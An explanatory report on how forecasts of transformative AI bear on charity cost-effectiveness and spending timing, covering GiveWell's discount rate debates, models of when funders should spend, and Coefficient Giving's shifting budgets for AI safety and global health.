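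The deworming figures assume that the income gains never fade. The Happier Lives Institute argues that they shrink over time. That would lower the total value but also make it less sensitive to AI, because a larger share would come in the early years. GiveWell relies mainly on a Kenyan trial that measured incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, so the trial has no data on the later decades of a working life.

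McGuire, Plant and Dupret note in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* that GiveWell attributed 34% of bednets' total effect to the extra income children will earn later. If that income benefit loses 63% of its value, as deworming does, and the benefit of saving lives loses none, bednets lose about 21% of their total value. They are still far less exposed to AI than deworming, but some of their benefit arrives more than three years later.

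Joshi changed the discount rate in a copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet. At 10%, the estimates for four deworming charities fell by 64–68%. One of them, the SCI Foundation, went from 13.5 times as good as cash transfers to 4.3 times. The estimates fell by 14% for the Against Malaria Foundation and by 9% for Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine. The estimate for Helen Keller's vitamin A programme rose by 3%, but only because Joshi compared it with cash transfers, which lost 11%.

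GiveWell gave a similar answer to Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short AI timelines. It wrote that a 10% discount rate would lower the income benefits of all four of its top charities but probably wouldn't remove any of them from the list. It expected deworming to look less cost-effective.

### What the critics and reviewers proposed

In 2022, GiveWell ran a contest for criticism of its research. Delaney (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that transformative AI was the sort of major change that temporal uncertainty should cover, and that 1.4% was incompatible with the timelines of many AI safety researchers. Delaney offered no new forecast, but argued that since GiveWell hadn't studied the question in depth either, it should adopt the views of people who had or explain why it disagreed.

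One of those people was Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, who gave even odds of transformative AI by 2040, then 18 years away. Her forecast implied a hazard of 3.8% a year. Delaney assumed that much of GiveWell's 1.4% was for other risks, so he added three percentage points to the total discount rate and got 7%. A survey of 738 experts with a median of 2059 implied a hazard of 1.9% a year, which Delaney converted to a total rate of about 5%. For the deworming charities, Delaney calculated losses of 45–46% at the 7% rate and 19% at the 5% rate, in line with the table.

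Both forecasts are now four years old. Ord's 2026 forecast has a median two years earlier than Cotra's. With that median and four fewer years to wait, the same method would now give a hazard of 5.6% instead of 3.8%.

In a companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates* (2022), Delaney makes an argument that partly offsets the first. If GiveWell is unsure of the right rate, it should calculate a programme's value at each plausible rate and average the results, because a rate below the average raises the value of deworming by more than a rate equally far above it reduces it. Suppose GiveWell thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average rate is 4%, but the average of deworming's values at 1% and 7% is 29% higher than its value at 4%. A funder who is uncertain about AI timelines should therefore discount deworming less than one who averages the forecasts into a single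 rate.

Joshi's entry to the contest tentatively proposed a total rate of 4.8%, which would lower deworming's cost-effectiveness by about 15%. Joshi raised temporal uncertainty from 1.4% to 2.3% and subtracted 0.1 percentage points because the rate itself is uncertain. Pandemics contributed 1 percentage point of the 2.3%, and nuclear weapons and other conflicts contributed 0.5 points each. AI contributed only 0.1 points, because Joshi started from Ord's earlier estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Joshi called the whole figure a quick estimate meant to show that more work could change the answer.

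The gap between 0.1% and 3.8% is mostly because Joshi and Delaney counted different events. Joshi counted only the chance that AI kills everyone, while Delaney counted the chance that it transforms the world in any way. GiveWell's definition, which includes major economic change, is closer to Delaney's.

GiveWell then paid the think tank Rethink Priorities for an outside review. Rethink Priorities' researchers studied the literature in June and July 2023 and spoke with 15 experts and stakeholders. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended raising the total rate from 4% to 4.3%, entirely because of slightly faster expected income growth and the correction of a small error in GiveWell's formula. The change would reduce the value of deworming by about 6%.

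Rethink Priorities spent less time on temporal uncertainty in its review, because it expected that progress there would be harder or that it was less likely to recommend a major change. It suggested keeping the 1.4% figure and explaining it better in public. To support that figure, it noted that other organisations linked to effective altruism put existential risk at between 0.1% and 2.3% a year. But existential risk leaves out a transformation that people survive, so the comparison doesn't answer Delaney.

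Rethink Priorities also found an inconsistency that could matter more than its main recommendation. Economists use η both for the returns on charitable spending and for how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer. GiveWell used an η of 1 to value income gains but 1.59 to calculate the discount rate. Using 1 for both would remove the part of the rate that covers rising incomes and lower the total to 2.3%, which would raise the value of deworming by 47%. Rethink Priorities did not say which value of η was right.

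It also tentatively supported GiveWell's practice of discounting health less than income. By then GiveWell was applying only the temporal uncertainty part of its discount rate to health benefits, so a higher hazard for AI could affect some of those benefits too.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published evaluations of the report in January 2026. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) judged both 4% and 4.3% reasonable and found little point in choosing between them, since the right rate probably varies by more than 0.3 percentage points between regions. This is a fair criticism of choosing between those two rates, but it doesn't apply to the disagreement about AI, which is over several percentage points.

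### Would AI cancel the benefits?

Including the full probability of transformative AI in the discount rate assumes that all remaining benefits disappear when it arrives. On that assumption, adding a 6.7% hazard for AI to GiveWell's existing 4% lowers the value of deworming by 70%. If AI's arrival would destroy only half of the remaining benefits, the value falls by 35%. Modelers therefore need to estimate how much of the benefit AI would destroy as well as when it might arrive. Commenters on Delaney's post gave several reasons to expect less damage than the first calculation assumes.

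One commenter suggested that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries much. Delaney agreed that this weakened the conclusion and admitted to assuming a rapid collapse or economic growth of at least 20% a year. Another participant expected any delay to matter little, unless people meant different things by "transformative" or some scientific problems proved very hard.

The size of the loss depends on how long transformative AI takes to reach the people being helped. Suppose there is an even chance of transformative AI within ten years, but it takes another ten to reach the villages where children are dewormed. With a discount rate of 4% for the first ten years and 9.3% after that, deworming loses 39% of its value instead of 63%. That loss is still about as large as the one Delaney's contest entry warned about.

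The method also assumes a constant annual hazard, which fits few real forecasts. Ord gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 3 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. A constant hazard that matches the 50% figure gives a 16% chance within 3 years and only about a 7% chance of arrival after 47 years. Ord's forecast puts much more probability on very late dates. Deworming loses a little over 40% of its value if the hazard is constant between Ord's three points but can change at each one, compared with almost 60% if it never changes. Delaney saw this problem and wrote that a proper model would track, year by year, the chance that no major change had yet happened.

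AI could even raise the estimated cost-effectiveness of programmes that save lives. A child saved from malaria in 2028 might live much longer, or much better, if AI improves medicine and ends poverty. The commenter who raised this point thought that life-saving programmes should be discounted only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe.

Whether to discount for transformative AI depends on how likely it is to kill people rather than extend their lives. Suppose, hypothetically, that a saved child would normally live 60 more years, and there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives in year 10. If it kills everyone in a tenth of those cases, the expected loss is 2.5 years of life. If it adds 20 years to the child's life in the rest, the expected gain is 9 years, so the possibility of AI makes saving the child more valuable overall. The gain and loss cancel out if AI has about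 a 29% chance of being fatal when it arrives. People who think the risk is higher than that would discount the lives saved, while people who think it is lower would value them more.

Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health giving. That is a reason to spend sooner, but not to value a bednet less today, because a death the net prevents in 2028 is still prevented if the economy booms in 2035.

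The boom matters more for income gains, and how much it matters depends on η. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer, and a dewormed child still grows up to earn the same percentage more than other people. That percentage gain is worth as much as before if η is 1, but only about a quarter as much if η is 1.59. If AI does most of the work and people live on transfers or investments, better health in childhood may no longer raise income at all.

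These objections reduce the discount but don't eliminate it for benefits that come decades later. GiveWell's definition of temporal uncertainty covers transformative AI, but its 1.4% rate is high enough to account for it only if the technology is very distant or would barely affect the benefits. Either view is defensible. For deaths prevented within a few years, the adjustment is small and could go in either direction.

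### GiveWell's position in 2026

GiveWell appears to have published no forecast of AI timelines and no explanation of how they affect its discount rate. It also doesn't seem to have changed the rate. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), another of the Unjournal's January evaluations, still recommended raising it from 4% to 4.3%. Changing the rate would be simple, since GiveWell's *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis*, which accompanies its bednet model, lists it as an input shared across models.

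In December 2025, GiveWell answered donors' questions in *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), some under the heading "The challenges of an uncertain future". The answers are about cuts to foreign aid and don't mention AI. GiveWell does write about AI as a research tool in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), which describes how staff asked AI models to criticise six areas of GiveWell's grantmaking. About 85% of the criticisms were mistaken or unlikely to matter, though the staff expected the models to keep improving.

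The lack of a position on AI timelines matters less for deworming than it once did. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities because the impact was too uncertain, though it still estimated that the programmes were highly cost-effective. GiveWell has since continued to fund deworming in Nigeria while winding down its support in Kenya and Pakistan. It said it was winding down support in Kenya because worm infections there had become much less common. Neither explanation involved AI.

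Some of GiveWell's newer work may be just as exposed to AI. In 2025 it began to focus on strengthening health systems, including supply chains, data systems and health financing. GiveWell researcher Meika Ball said such programmes could be very cost-effective if their effects last a long time, and that estimating whether they will is a key challenge. AI timelines are directly relevant to that estimate.

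GiveWell is growing quickly. It set its funding bar at 8x in November 2025 and had lowered it to 6x by May 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the lower bar may lead to about $90 million in grants this year that GiveWell might not otherwise have made. GiveWell committed $418 million in all of 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it had already committed more than $400 million that year. Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. GiveWell says its research team grew from 38 people to 85 in about two years.

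In August 2026, GiveWell announced its largest grant, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) estimates that 46 million of these nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and that the grant will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. The charity will distribute the nets from 2027 to 2029, and nets there last only 18 to 24 months. Even if transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance that it arrives before the last of these nets wear out is less than 30%.

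GiveWell attributes its growth to a larger and more experienced research team, a search for bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and higher expected donations. It also wants to be ready for substantial new philanthropic money in the coming years. It doesn't cite short AI timelines, though a funder worried about them might well lower its cost-effectiveness bar and buy more bednets. If some of the new money comes from people who got rich from AI, AI will affect GiveWell's budget without being part of its cost-effectiveness model.

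GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) sets a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032, and expects more than $1 billion for other programmes in 2027. GiveWell says the malaria total will depend on how much money it has, whether good programmes can expand, whether countries want them, and how they compare with its other options, but it doesn't mention the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2032.

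## If transformative AI may come soon, should funders spend faster?

GiveWell's malaria target runs to 2032 and the Gates Foundation's spending plan to 2045. Transformative AI could arrive before either date, which may be a reason for funders to save less for later years.

### Two reasons to spend sooner

Transformative AI could make money saved for later useless. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) argues that if superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, a donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help. Both outcomes favour giving to global health now. A foundation could also keep its money but lose its influence, because AI systems or the few people who control them make the decisions that matter.

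AI could also bring new donors. If other people will give far more in 2029 than they do today, they will fund the best grants of that year, and a dollar held back until then will go to a weaker grant than it could fund now. This argument holds even without transformative AI, as long as AI companies stay very valuable and their owners give much of that value away.

Nobody knows how much they will give. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate by Stripe's Nan Ransohoff that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July discussion in Asterisk, Alexander Berger put the figure at perhaps $400 billion. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would add about $40 billion, roughly five times what the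 Gates Foundation spends. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replied that wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year, which would come to $4–6 billion. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) projects $50–100 billion a year.

Coefficient Giving is spending faster for both reasons, but it ranks the expected money from new donors above AI. The order matters because the two reasons favour different grants. A funder who fears that later money will be useless should prefer grants that produce results quickly. A funder who expects a wave of new donors has reason to build organisations that can use their money well, even if that takes five years, though much of that work will be wasted if transformative AI arrives in three.

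### A budget with two periods

A small example shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose a funder has a pot of 100 to divide between now and later, and unspent money earns no interest. Returns are logarithmic (η = 1) in both periods. There is a chance p that later spending turns out to be worthless, and other donors are expected to add an amount W in the later period. If the funder spends x now, the expected good is

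ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(100 + W − x)

As with a split between causes, the last dollar should do the same expected good in each period:

1/x = (1 − p) / (100 + W − x)

Solving for x gives

x = (100 + W) / (2 − p)

| Chance that later spending is worthless | Spend now if no new donors are coming | Spend now if new donors will add 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 |
| 30% | 59 | 88 |

The 30% could be the product of a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before the later period and a 60% chance that money is useless if it does.

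In this example, the new donors matter more than AI does. A funder who ignored the 30% risk and split the pot evenly would do as much good as one who spent about 98 correctly. For a funder who ignored the new donors, the equivalent figure would be about 91.

The formula treats W as a known amount, which makes the case for spending now look stronger than it is. Suppose new donors are equally likely to add nothing or 100. The average is still 50, but the funder should now spend 61 instead of 75, because running short in a year when nobody else gives would be very harmful. With the 30% risk from AI as well, it should spend 70 instead of 88. Real forecasts are at least this uncertain. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), future funding is as likely to be much larger than the organization anticipates as to be low or zero.

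The two reasons may also overlap. AI fortunes will probably be largest if AI advances very quickly, which is also when later spending is most likely to be worthless. If the new money arrived only in those cases, it would give the funder no extra reason to hurry, and the answer would go back to 59.

### Fast and slow programmes

Tristan Cook built a more detailed model in 2022 for funders of global health and animal welfare. It divides their options into fast and slow programmes. Fast programmes, such as pain relief, help only in the year the money is spent. Slow programmes, such as education or animal welfare laws, help a little in the first year and keep helping for many years, though their effects gradually fade.

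For each year, the model adds the benefits of that year's fast spending to the benefits still coming from earlier slow spending. It multiplies the total by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived yet, so benefits after AGI arrives don't count, and applies an ordinary discount rate. It then finds how much to spend on each type each year to do the most good overall.

In Cook's main example, the funder's capital grows by 5% a year and the discount rate for risks other than AGI is 3%. Cook also assumes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast programme does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. The funder has a 50% chance of getting a year's warning of AGI, and if it does, it spends all its remaining money on fast programmes.

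Cook then moved the dates earlier, to a 50% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and kept the other inputs the same. Under the best plan, the funder now spent more on fast programmes. Some spending on fast programmes made sense under either forecast, because the funder would already have paid for the best slow ones.

These inputs imply that a slow programme needs between five and six years to overtake a fast one. If a funder in 2022 gave even odds of AGI by 2030, with the same chance of arrival each year, the best slow programme would do about 1.3 times as much expected good as the best fast one. For someone who gives even odds by 2030 today, as Kokotajlo did in March, only about four years remain, and the ratio falls to about 0.9. A funder whose expected date stays the same can therefore have reason to change its plans as that date gets closer.

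Cook only weakly endorsed the conclusions that these funders should allow for AGI when they assess slow programmes, spend slightly faster, and consider both fast programmes and a plan for spending everything at short notice. Cook built the model for illustration and warned that it was sensitive to its inputs. It also assumes that opportunities stay constant, so it leaves out new donors.

In the exchange on ScienceMon's post, Cook responded to Jackson Wagner, who thought it almost a parody for a funder to become convinced that AGI was close and then pour money into quick relief instead of trying to influence the transition. Cook agreed that dumping the money at the last minute would be a bit silly, but still thought a higher rate of spending was reasonable. Wagner's objection is about how to divide money between causes, so it gives a funder that stays in global health no reason to spend more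 slowly.

### How fast should AI safety funders spend?

AI safety funders face a more direct deadline, since most of their work has to be finished before transformative AI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that these funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5–15% better than spending only the interest.

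Large mistakes about timelines reduce the value of a funder's spending more than small ones. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models a funder that was nearly certain of medium timelines and becomes nearly certain of short ones. Changing its spending to match raises the model's measure of value by 40%. A funder that switches from short to medium timelines gains 20% by adjusting its spending.

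Other models give quite different rates for similar timelines. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* recommends spending 5% a year for the first decade if AGI is expected in about ten years, and a peak of 3% if expected around 2050. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumed a median timeline of seven years and got spending of about 20% in the first year, with smaller amounts later.

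Dickens assumes that a donor who knew when transformative AI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then. If it were five years away, the donor would give 20% of the starting money each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely gives 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. The method is easy to use, but it assumes that even giving is best and doesn't account for whether a grant in 2027 does more good than one in 2031. A funder's choice of model can therefore affect the recommended spending rate as much as its forecast does.

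### Patient philanthropy

Some economists and donors think most givers already give too quickly. They favour patient philanthropy, which means investing the money and giving it away much later, perhaps after a century. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies the argument to cash gifts to very poor people. Shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the past 125 years, while income at the world's 10th percentile has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35. If a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, an invested gift will do more good later as long as it grows faster than the recipients' incomes. At these rates, giving after 20 years would do about 64% more good than giving now.

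A chance of about 2.5% a year that the saved money becomes useless would cancel that advantage. If AI's arrival made the money useless, waiting would still be slightly better than giving now at the 2.1% yearly chance implied by the expert survey, but worse at the 5.6% implied by Ord's forecast. The advantage also shrinks if extra income loses value faster as people get richer (a higher η). At the η of 1.59 that GiveWell used in its discount rate, a small gift gains only about 1% a year by waiting.

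The comparison uses cash gifts, and a commenter on the post noted that the best health programmes may run out of room for more funding as other donors support them. A funder who waits five years would then miss five years of their benefits. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in a global share fund themselves. If they would rather spend it now, a foundation that invests it for them is overriding their choice. One reply is that the eventual beneficiaries would be different people, who may need the money too.

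Even a patient funder has to consider what other funders are doing. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who pay for the same things but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, the patient ones spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later. In the two-period example, if other donors add 50 now and nothing later, and AI poses no risk, the funder should spend only 25 of its 100 now. A temporary surge by one large funder can therefore give others a reason to wait, unless they expect even more money to follow.

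### Would AI shares change the answer?

Investing in AI might return much more than 5.2% a year. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson suggest that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times. They argue that AGI isn't a hard deadline for spending, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up its own development.

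High investment returns don't always favour waiting. In the two-period example without new donors, the funder should spend half the pot now even if the other half will grow tenfold. Each saved dollar grows into more dollars, but each of those does less good because more money is being spent in the later period. If the good done grows logarithmically with spending, these two effects cancel out exactly.

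Whether new donors change this result depends on how they invest. If they will add 50 however AI shares perform, while the funder's own savings grow tenfold, the funder should spend about 53 now instead of 75. If the new donors' money also grows tenfold, the funder should still spend 75. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) argues that the second case is the realistic one, because future donors who expect transformative AI already hold AI shares. In her example, a donor's $1 billion is half of all philanthropic funding this year. After everyone's investments have grown tenfold, the donor has $10 billion in a field that receives $1 trillion a year.

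Flatter returns would strengthen MacAskill's case for saving. At the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell's programmes, a funder whose savings would only double should spend 24% of its budget now. A 30% chance that later spending is worthless would raise that to 45%. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that returns may be flatter because AI workers could remove the hiring limits that keep organisations from growing quickly. But MacAskill worries that philanthropy may also depend on learning from successive real-world attempts, which AI workers couldn't speed up. Forethought adds that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

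According to a post by Carol N, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund preferred 30–50%. A comment on the post quotes a harsher reply from Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that by the time the money has grown, people will be dead, will have already lost, or will be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N traces the dispute partly to values. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so money could still matter a great deal after the worst danger has passed.

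The size of the returns is also uncertain. A commenter on Dickens's post expected 50–100% a year from funds that specialise in AI, based on their recent results. Dickens, who generally assumes 5% after inflation, replied that shares with especially strong returns over three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards. Expecting AI shares to keep beating the market requires a reason to think their prices don't already reflect the good news.

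### Better knowledge and greater need

Waiting also gives funders time to learn which grants work and lets them avoid funding weak projects when good ones are scarce. Forethought warns that overspending could attract grifters or distort a field. But funders learn partly by making grants, and organisations become able to use large sums partly by receiving smaller ones. Carol N argues that both processes take calendar time. A foundation that makes no grants until 2030 may know little more then about how good its judgement is than it does today.

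AI may make some problems cheaper to solve. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which AI cuts the cost of fixing a problem from $10 billion to $5 billion within ten years. Waiting would then make sense if the damage is reversible. A funder could postpone cleaning up a polluted river, but not preventing malaria, because later progress can't reverse deaths.

AI could also leave more people in need. Replying to ScienceMon, Caleb Maresca suggested that AI might replace almost all human labour, leaving billions without work or savings while owners of capital grew richer. A donor who had saved would then have more to give when people needed it most. Wagner thought this scenario was too specific to plan around, and maybe not especially likely.

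A future doesn't need to be the most likely one to affect the budget. Suppose there is a 30% chance that later spending is worthless, a 30% chance that it does twice as much good as expected, and a 40% chance that nothing changes. The first two possibilities cancel out, and without new donors the funder should go back to spending 50 now. To justify spending faster because of AI, a funder therefore has to show that AI will reduce the value of later giving on average. A large chance of abundance or extinction isn't enough by itself.

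### Investments that rise with the need

A funder that does save can choose investments that will be worth most when it most needs the money, a strategy called mission hedging. Suppose an AI safety funder thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that its money will matter three times as much if progress is fast. One portfolio will be worth 100 either way. Another will be worth 150 if progress is fast and 50 if it is slow. Both have the same average value, but with logarithmic returns the second does as much good as having 14% more money in the first.

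AI shares might give a safety funder more money if AI advances quickly, when it needs the money most. For a global health funder that expects fast AI progress to end poverty, money will matter most if AI stalls. AI shares would probably fall in that case, and new donors relying on them would have less to give. This funder therefore has reason to hold other assets, and to be careful about spending now on the assumption that AI wealth will replace the money.

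The strategy could fail for safety funders too. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* points out that effective altruist donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and suggests that AI shares would probably crash in the futures where AGI goes badly and the need is greatest. It also gives the counterargument that a crash would most likely mean AI had proved less powerful than expected. Timing could matter more than either point. AI companies may be worth most in the last years before a disaster, when safety work is most urgent, but a funder can use those gains only if it sells in time and has good projects ready to fund.

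## How has Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, changed its allocations?

Coefficient Giving is expected to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, about six times the $168 million it spent in 2024. Also in 2026, it committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, ten times what it gave GiveWell in 2025. Coefficient could increase both budgets because it has much more money than before and expects still more. Its staff cite AI timelines as the first reason for the AI safety budget and the second reason for the global health budget.

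### The shortage of 2022–2024

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held many shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the assets had since recovered about half of the loss. Another large funder, the Future Fund, closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used the fund to pay for work on AI risk and pandemics.

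At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff began to review how Moskovitz and Tuna should divide their money between global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, mainly AI and pandemics. They decided to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if they could find good enough grants. They also cut their support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, the same as in 2020.

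Shorter AI timelines were only a small part of the argument. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without it, expected future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half, and if returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do more than twice as much good. The loss of assets also weakened the case for global health grants, because it raised the bar for cost-effectiveness. Most health grants are close to that bar, so raising it slightly excludes many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary more in cost-effectiveness, so fewer of them are close to the bar. Berger added that rapid progress in AI had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from it, which made it more important to avoid bad ones.

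GiveWell had also become better at attracting other large donors, who were filling its best funding gaps, and Open Philanthropy's newer research and policy programmes looked more cost-effective. After Open Philanthropy announced its plans in 2023, GiveWell didn't expect the support to continue beyond 2025.

### Totals and shares

The shortage didn't last. According to Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures' available assets were about 50% higher by December 2025 than at the end of 2023. The table shows how the main budgets changed, with each one's approximate share of all giving in brackets.

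| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All giving | $600–700 million | Over $1 billion | Not yet known |
| AI safety, including security and field-building | $168 million (26%) | $351 million (35%) | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety research, part of the row above | $46 million (7%) | $157 million (16%) | Not yet known |
| Biosecurity | $30 million (5%) | $65 million (6%) | Over $150 million by early September |
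| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million (13%) | $100 million (10%) | $1 billion committed |

Between 2024 and 2025, AI safety funding grew in dollars and as a share of the total. GiveWell received slightly more money but a smaller share, because the total grew faster. The 2024 total comes from a discussion of *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, and the shares for that year are based on an assumed total of $650 million.

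In 2026, by contrast, AI safety's share of Coefficient's giving would stay close to its 2025 level of 35%, although the amount almost tripled. If everything apart from AI safety, biosecurity and GiveWell stays at its 2025 level of about $480 million, Coefficient's total would be about $2.6 billion, and AI safety would make up 38% of it. If those other programmes doubled instead, AI safety's share would be 32%. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) put global health at about 35% of Coefficient's giving in 2025, catastrophic risks at 50% and animal welfare at 10%. Under both assumptions, global health would rise to almost half in 2026.

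That estimate treats commitments as spending, and some of the money will probably go out later. GiveWell will receive around $1.5 billion in 2026 if its other donors give about $500 million again, but it expects to make grants of only about $1 billion. The rest could pay for grants in 2027. Some of the larger AI safety grants also cover two or three years.

The shares also don't show exactly what Coefficient's leaders would choose, because donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the 2025 total, and many of them support only particular causes. Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it was becoming less accurate to think of the organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top.

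Outsiders have struggled to track these changes. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, combined several funders' grant databases and at first concluded that AI and other long-term priorities were drawing money away from global health. Jacco withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing data and pointed to a sign that Open Philanthropy's database might omit as much as half of the funder's catastrophic-risk spending for 2025. One reader calculated from the original data that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9% for global health and by 13% for long-term and catastrophic risks. Coefficient now displays only selected grants, according to a reply in the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, which makes checking harder.

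### AI safety outgrows the plan

Berger spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that people with short timelines had recently made much more accurate predictions than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had half expected AI progress to slow down, though he saw no strong reason why it would. He now treats continued fast progress as the default. He mentions that AI systems were starting to do significant parts of engineering projects, and that new models were passing benchmarks sooner than most superforecasters and specialists had predicted. He admits that projecting recent trends forward can drive financial bubbles.

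Coefficient spreads its AI grants over work that seems useful in many possible futures. But in 2025 Claire Zabel, one of its longest-serving AI grantmakers, launched a team to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across a range of timelines. Coefficient gives no figure for how it divides its money between the two approaches.

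The March letter also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff time was scarce. A grantmaker can expand an existing organisation quickly, while creating a new one takes far more work per dollar at first. But the new one may be able to use much more money later, and Berger preferred creating new organisations if Coefficient had to choose. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an insider's account of the same limit, reports that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

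AI giving rose anyway. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September, reports that the funder committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Staff had simplified approvals, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute where leading mathematicians would work on AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation.

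Grants also became much larger. Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient says it still expects to turn down many good proposals, though a funder that measures its output in dollars could be tempted to accept weaker ones.

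Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, leads this work. The September post's first reason for urgency is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, potentially within the next few years. Oehlsen's own timelines have also shortened, partly because AI agents write code so well and AI companies' revenues have grown so fast. The second reason is that a wave of new donors may be coming. Oehlsen thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long, so the case for the larger budget doesn't depend entirely on short timelines.

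### How GiveWell's $175 million became $1 billion

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving for the year. On 23 July 2026, it raised the sum to $1 billion. It had previously taken a decade to commit slightly more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. It calls the increase a one-off surge.

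The main reason was that Coefficient expected more funding in future, from Good Ventures and others, which would leave only weaker grants for any money it held back. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums.

Coefficient's forecast had changed a lot in a few months, because much of the expected money depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". Coefficient didn't name the assets in its July announcement. Shares in AI companies are the obvious candidates, since Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to bring a surge of new philanthropy.

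Progress in AI capabilities was a secondary factor. Coefficient thinks transformative AI could reduce the need for global health giving, so it treats a higher chance or earlier arrival of such AI as a reason to spend a fixed global health budget faster. This reasoning doesn't establish how large that budget should be relative to the one for AI safety.

Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, say in the announcement that their timelines differ, though neither gives a date. They call the implications for their portfolio "more nuanced", and Coefficient has opened a call for proposals on the subject. Two people with different timelines could still agree on the $1 billion, because its main justification would hold for both.

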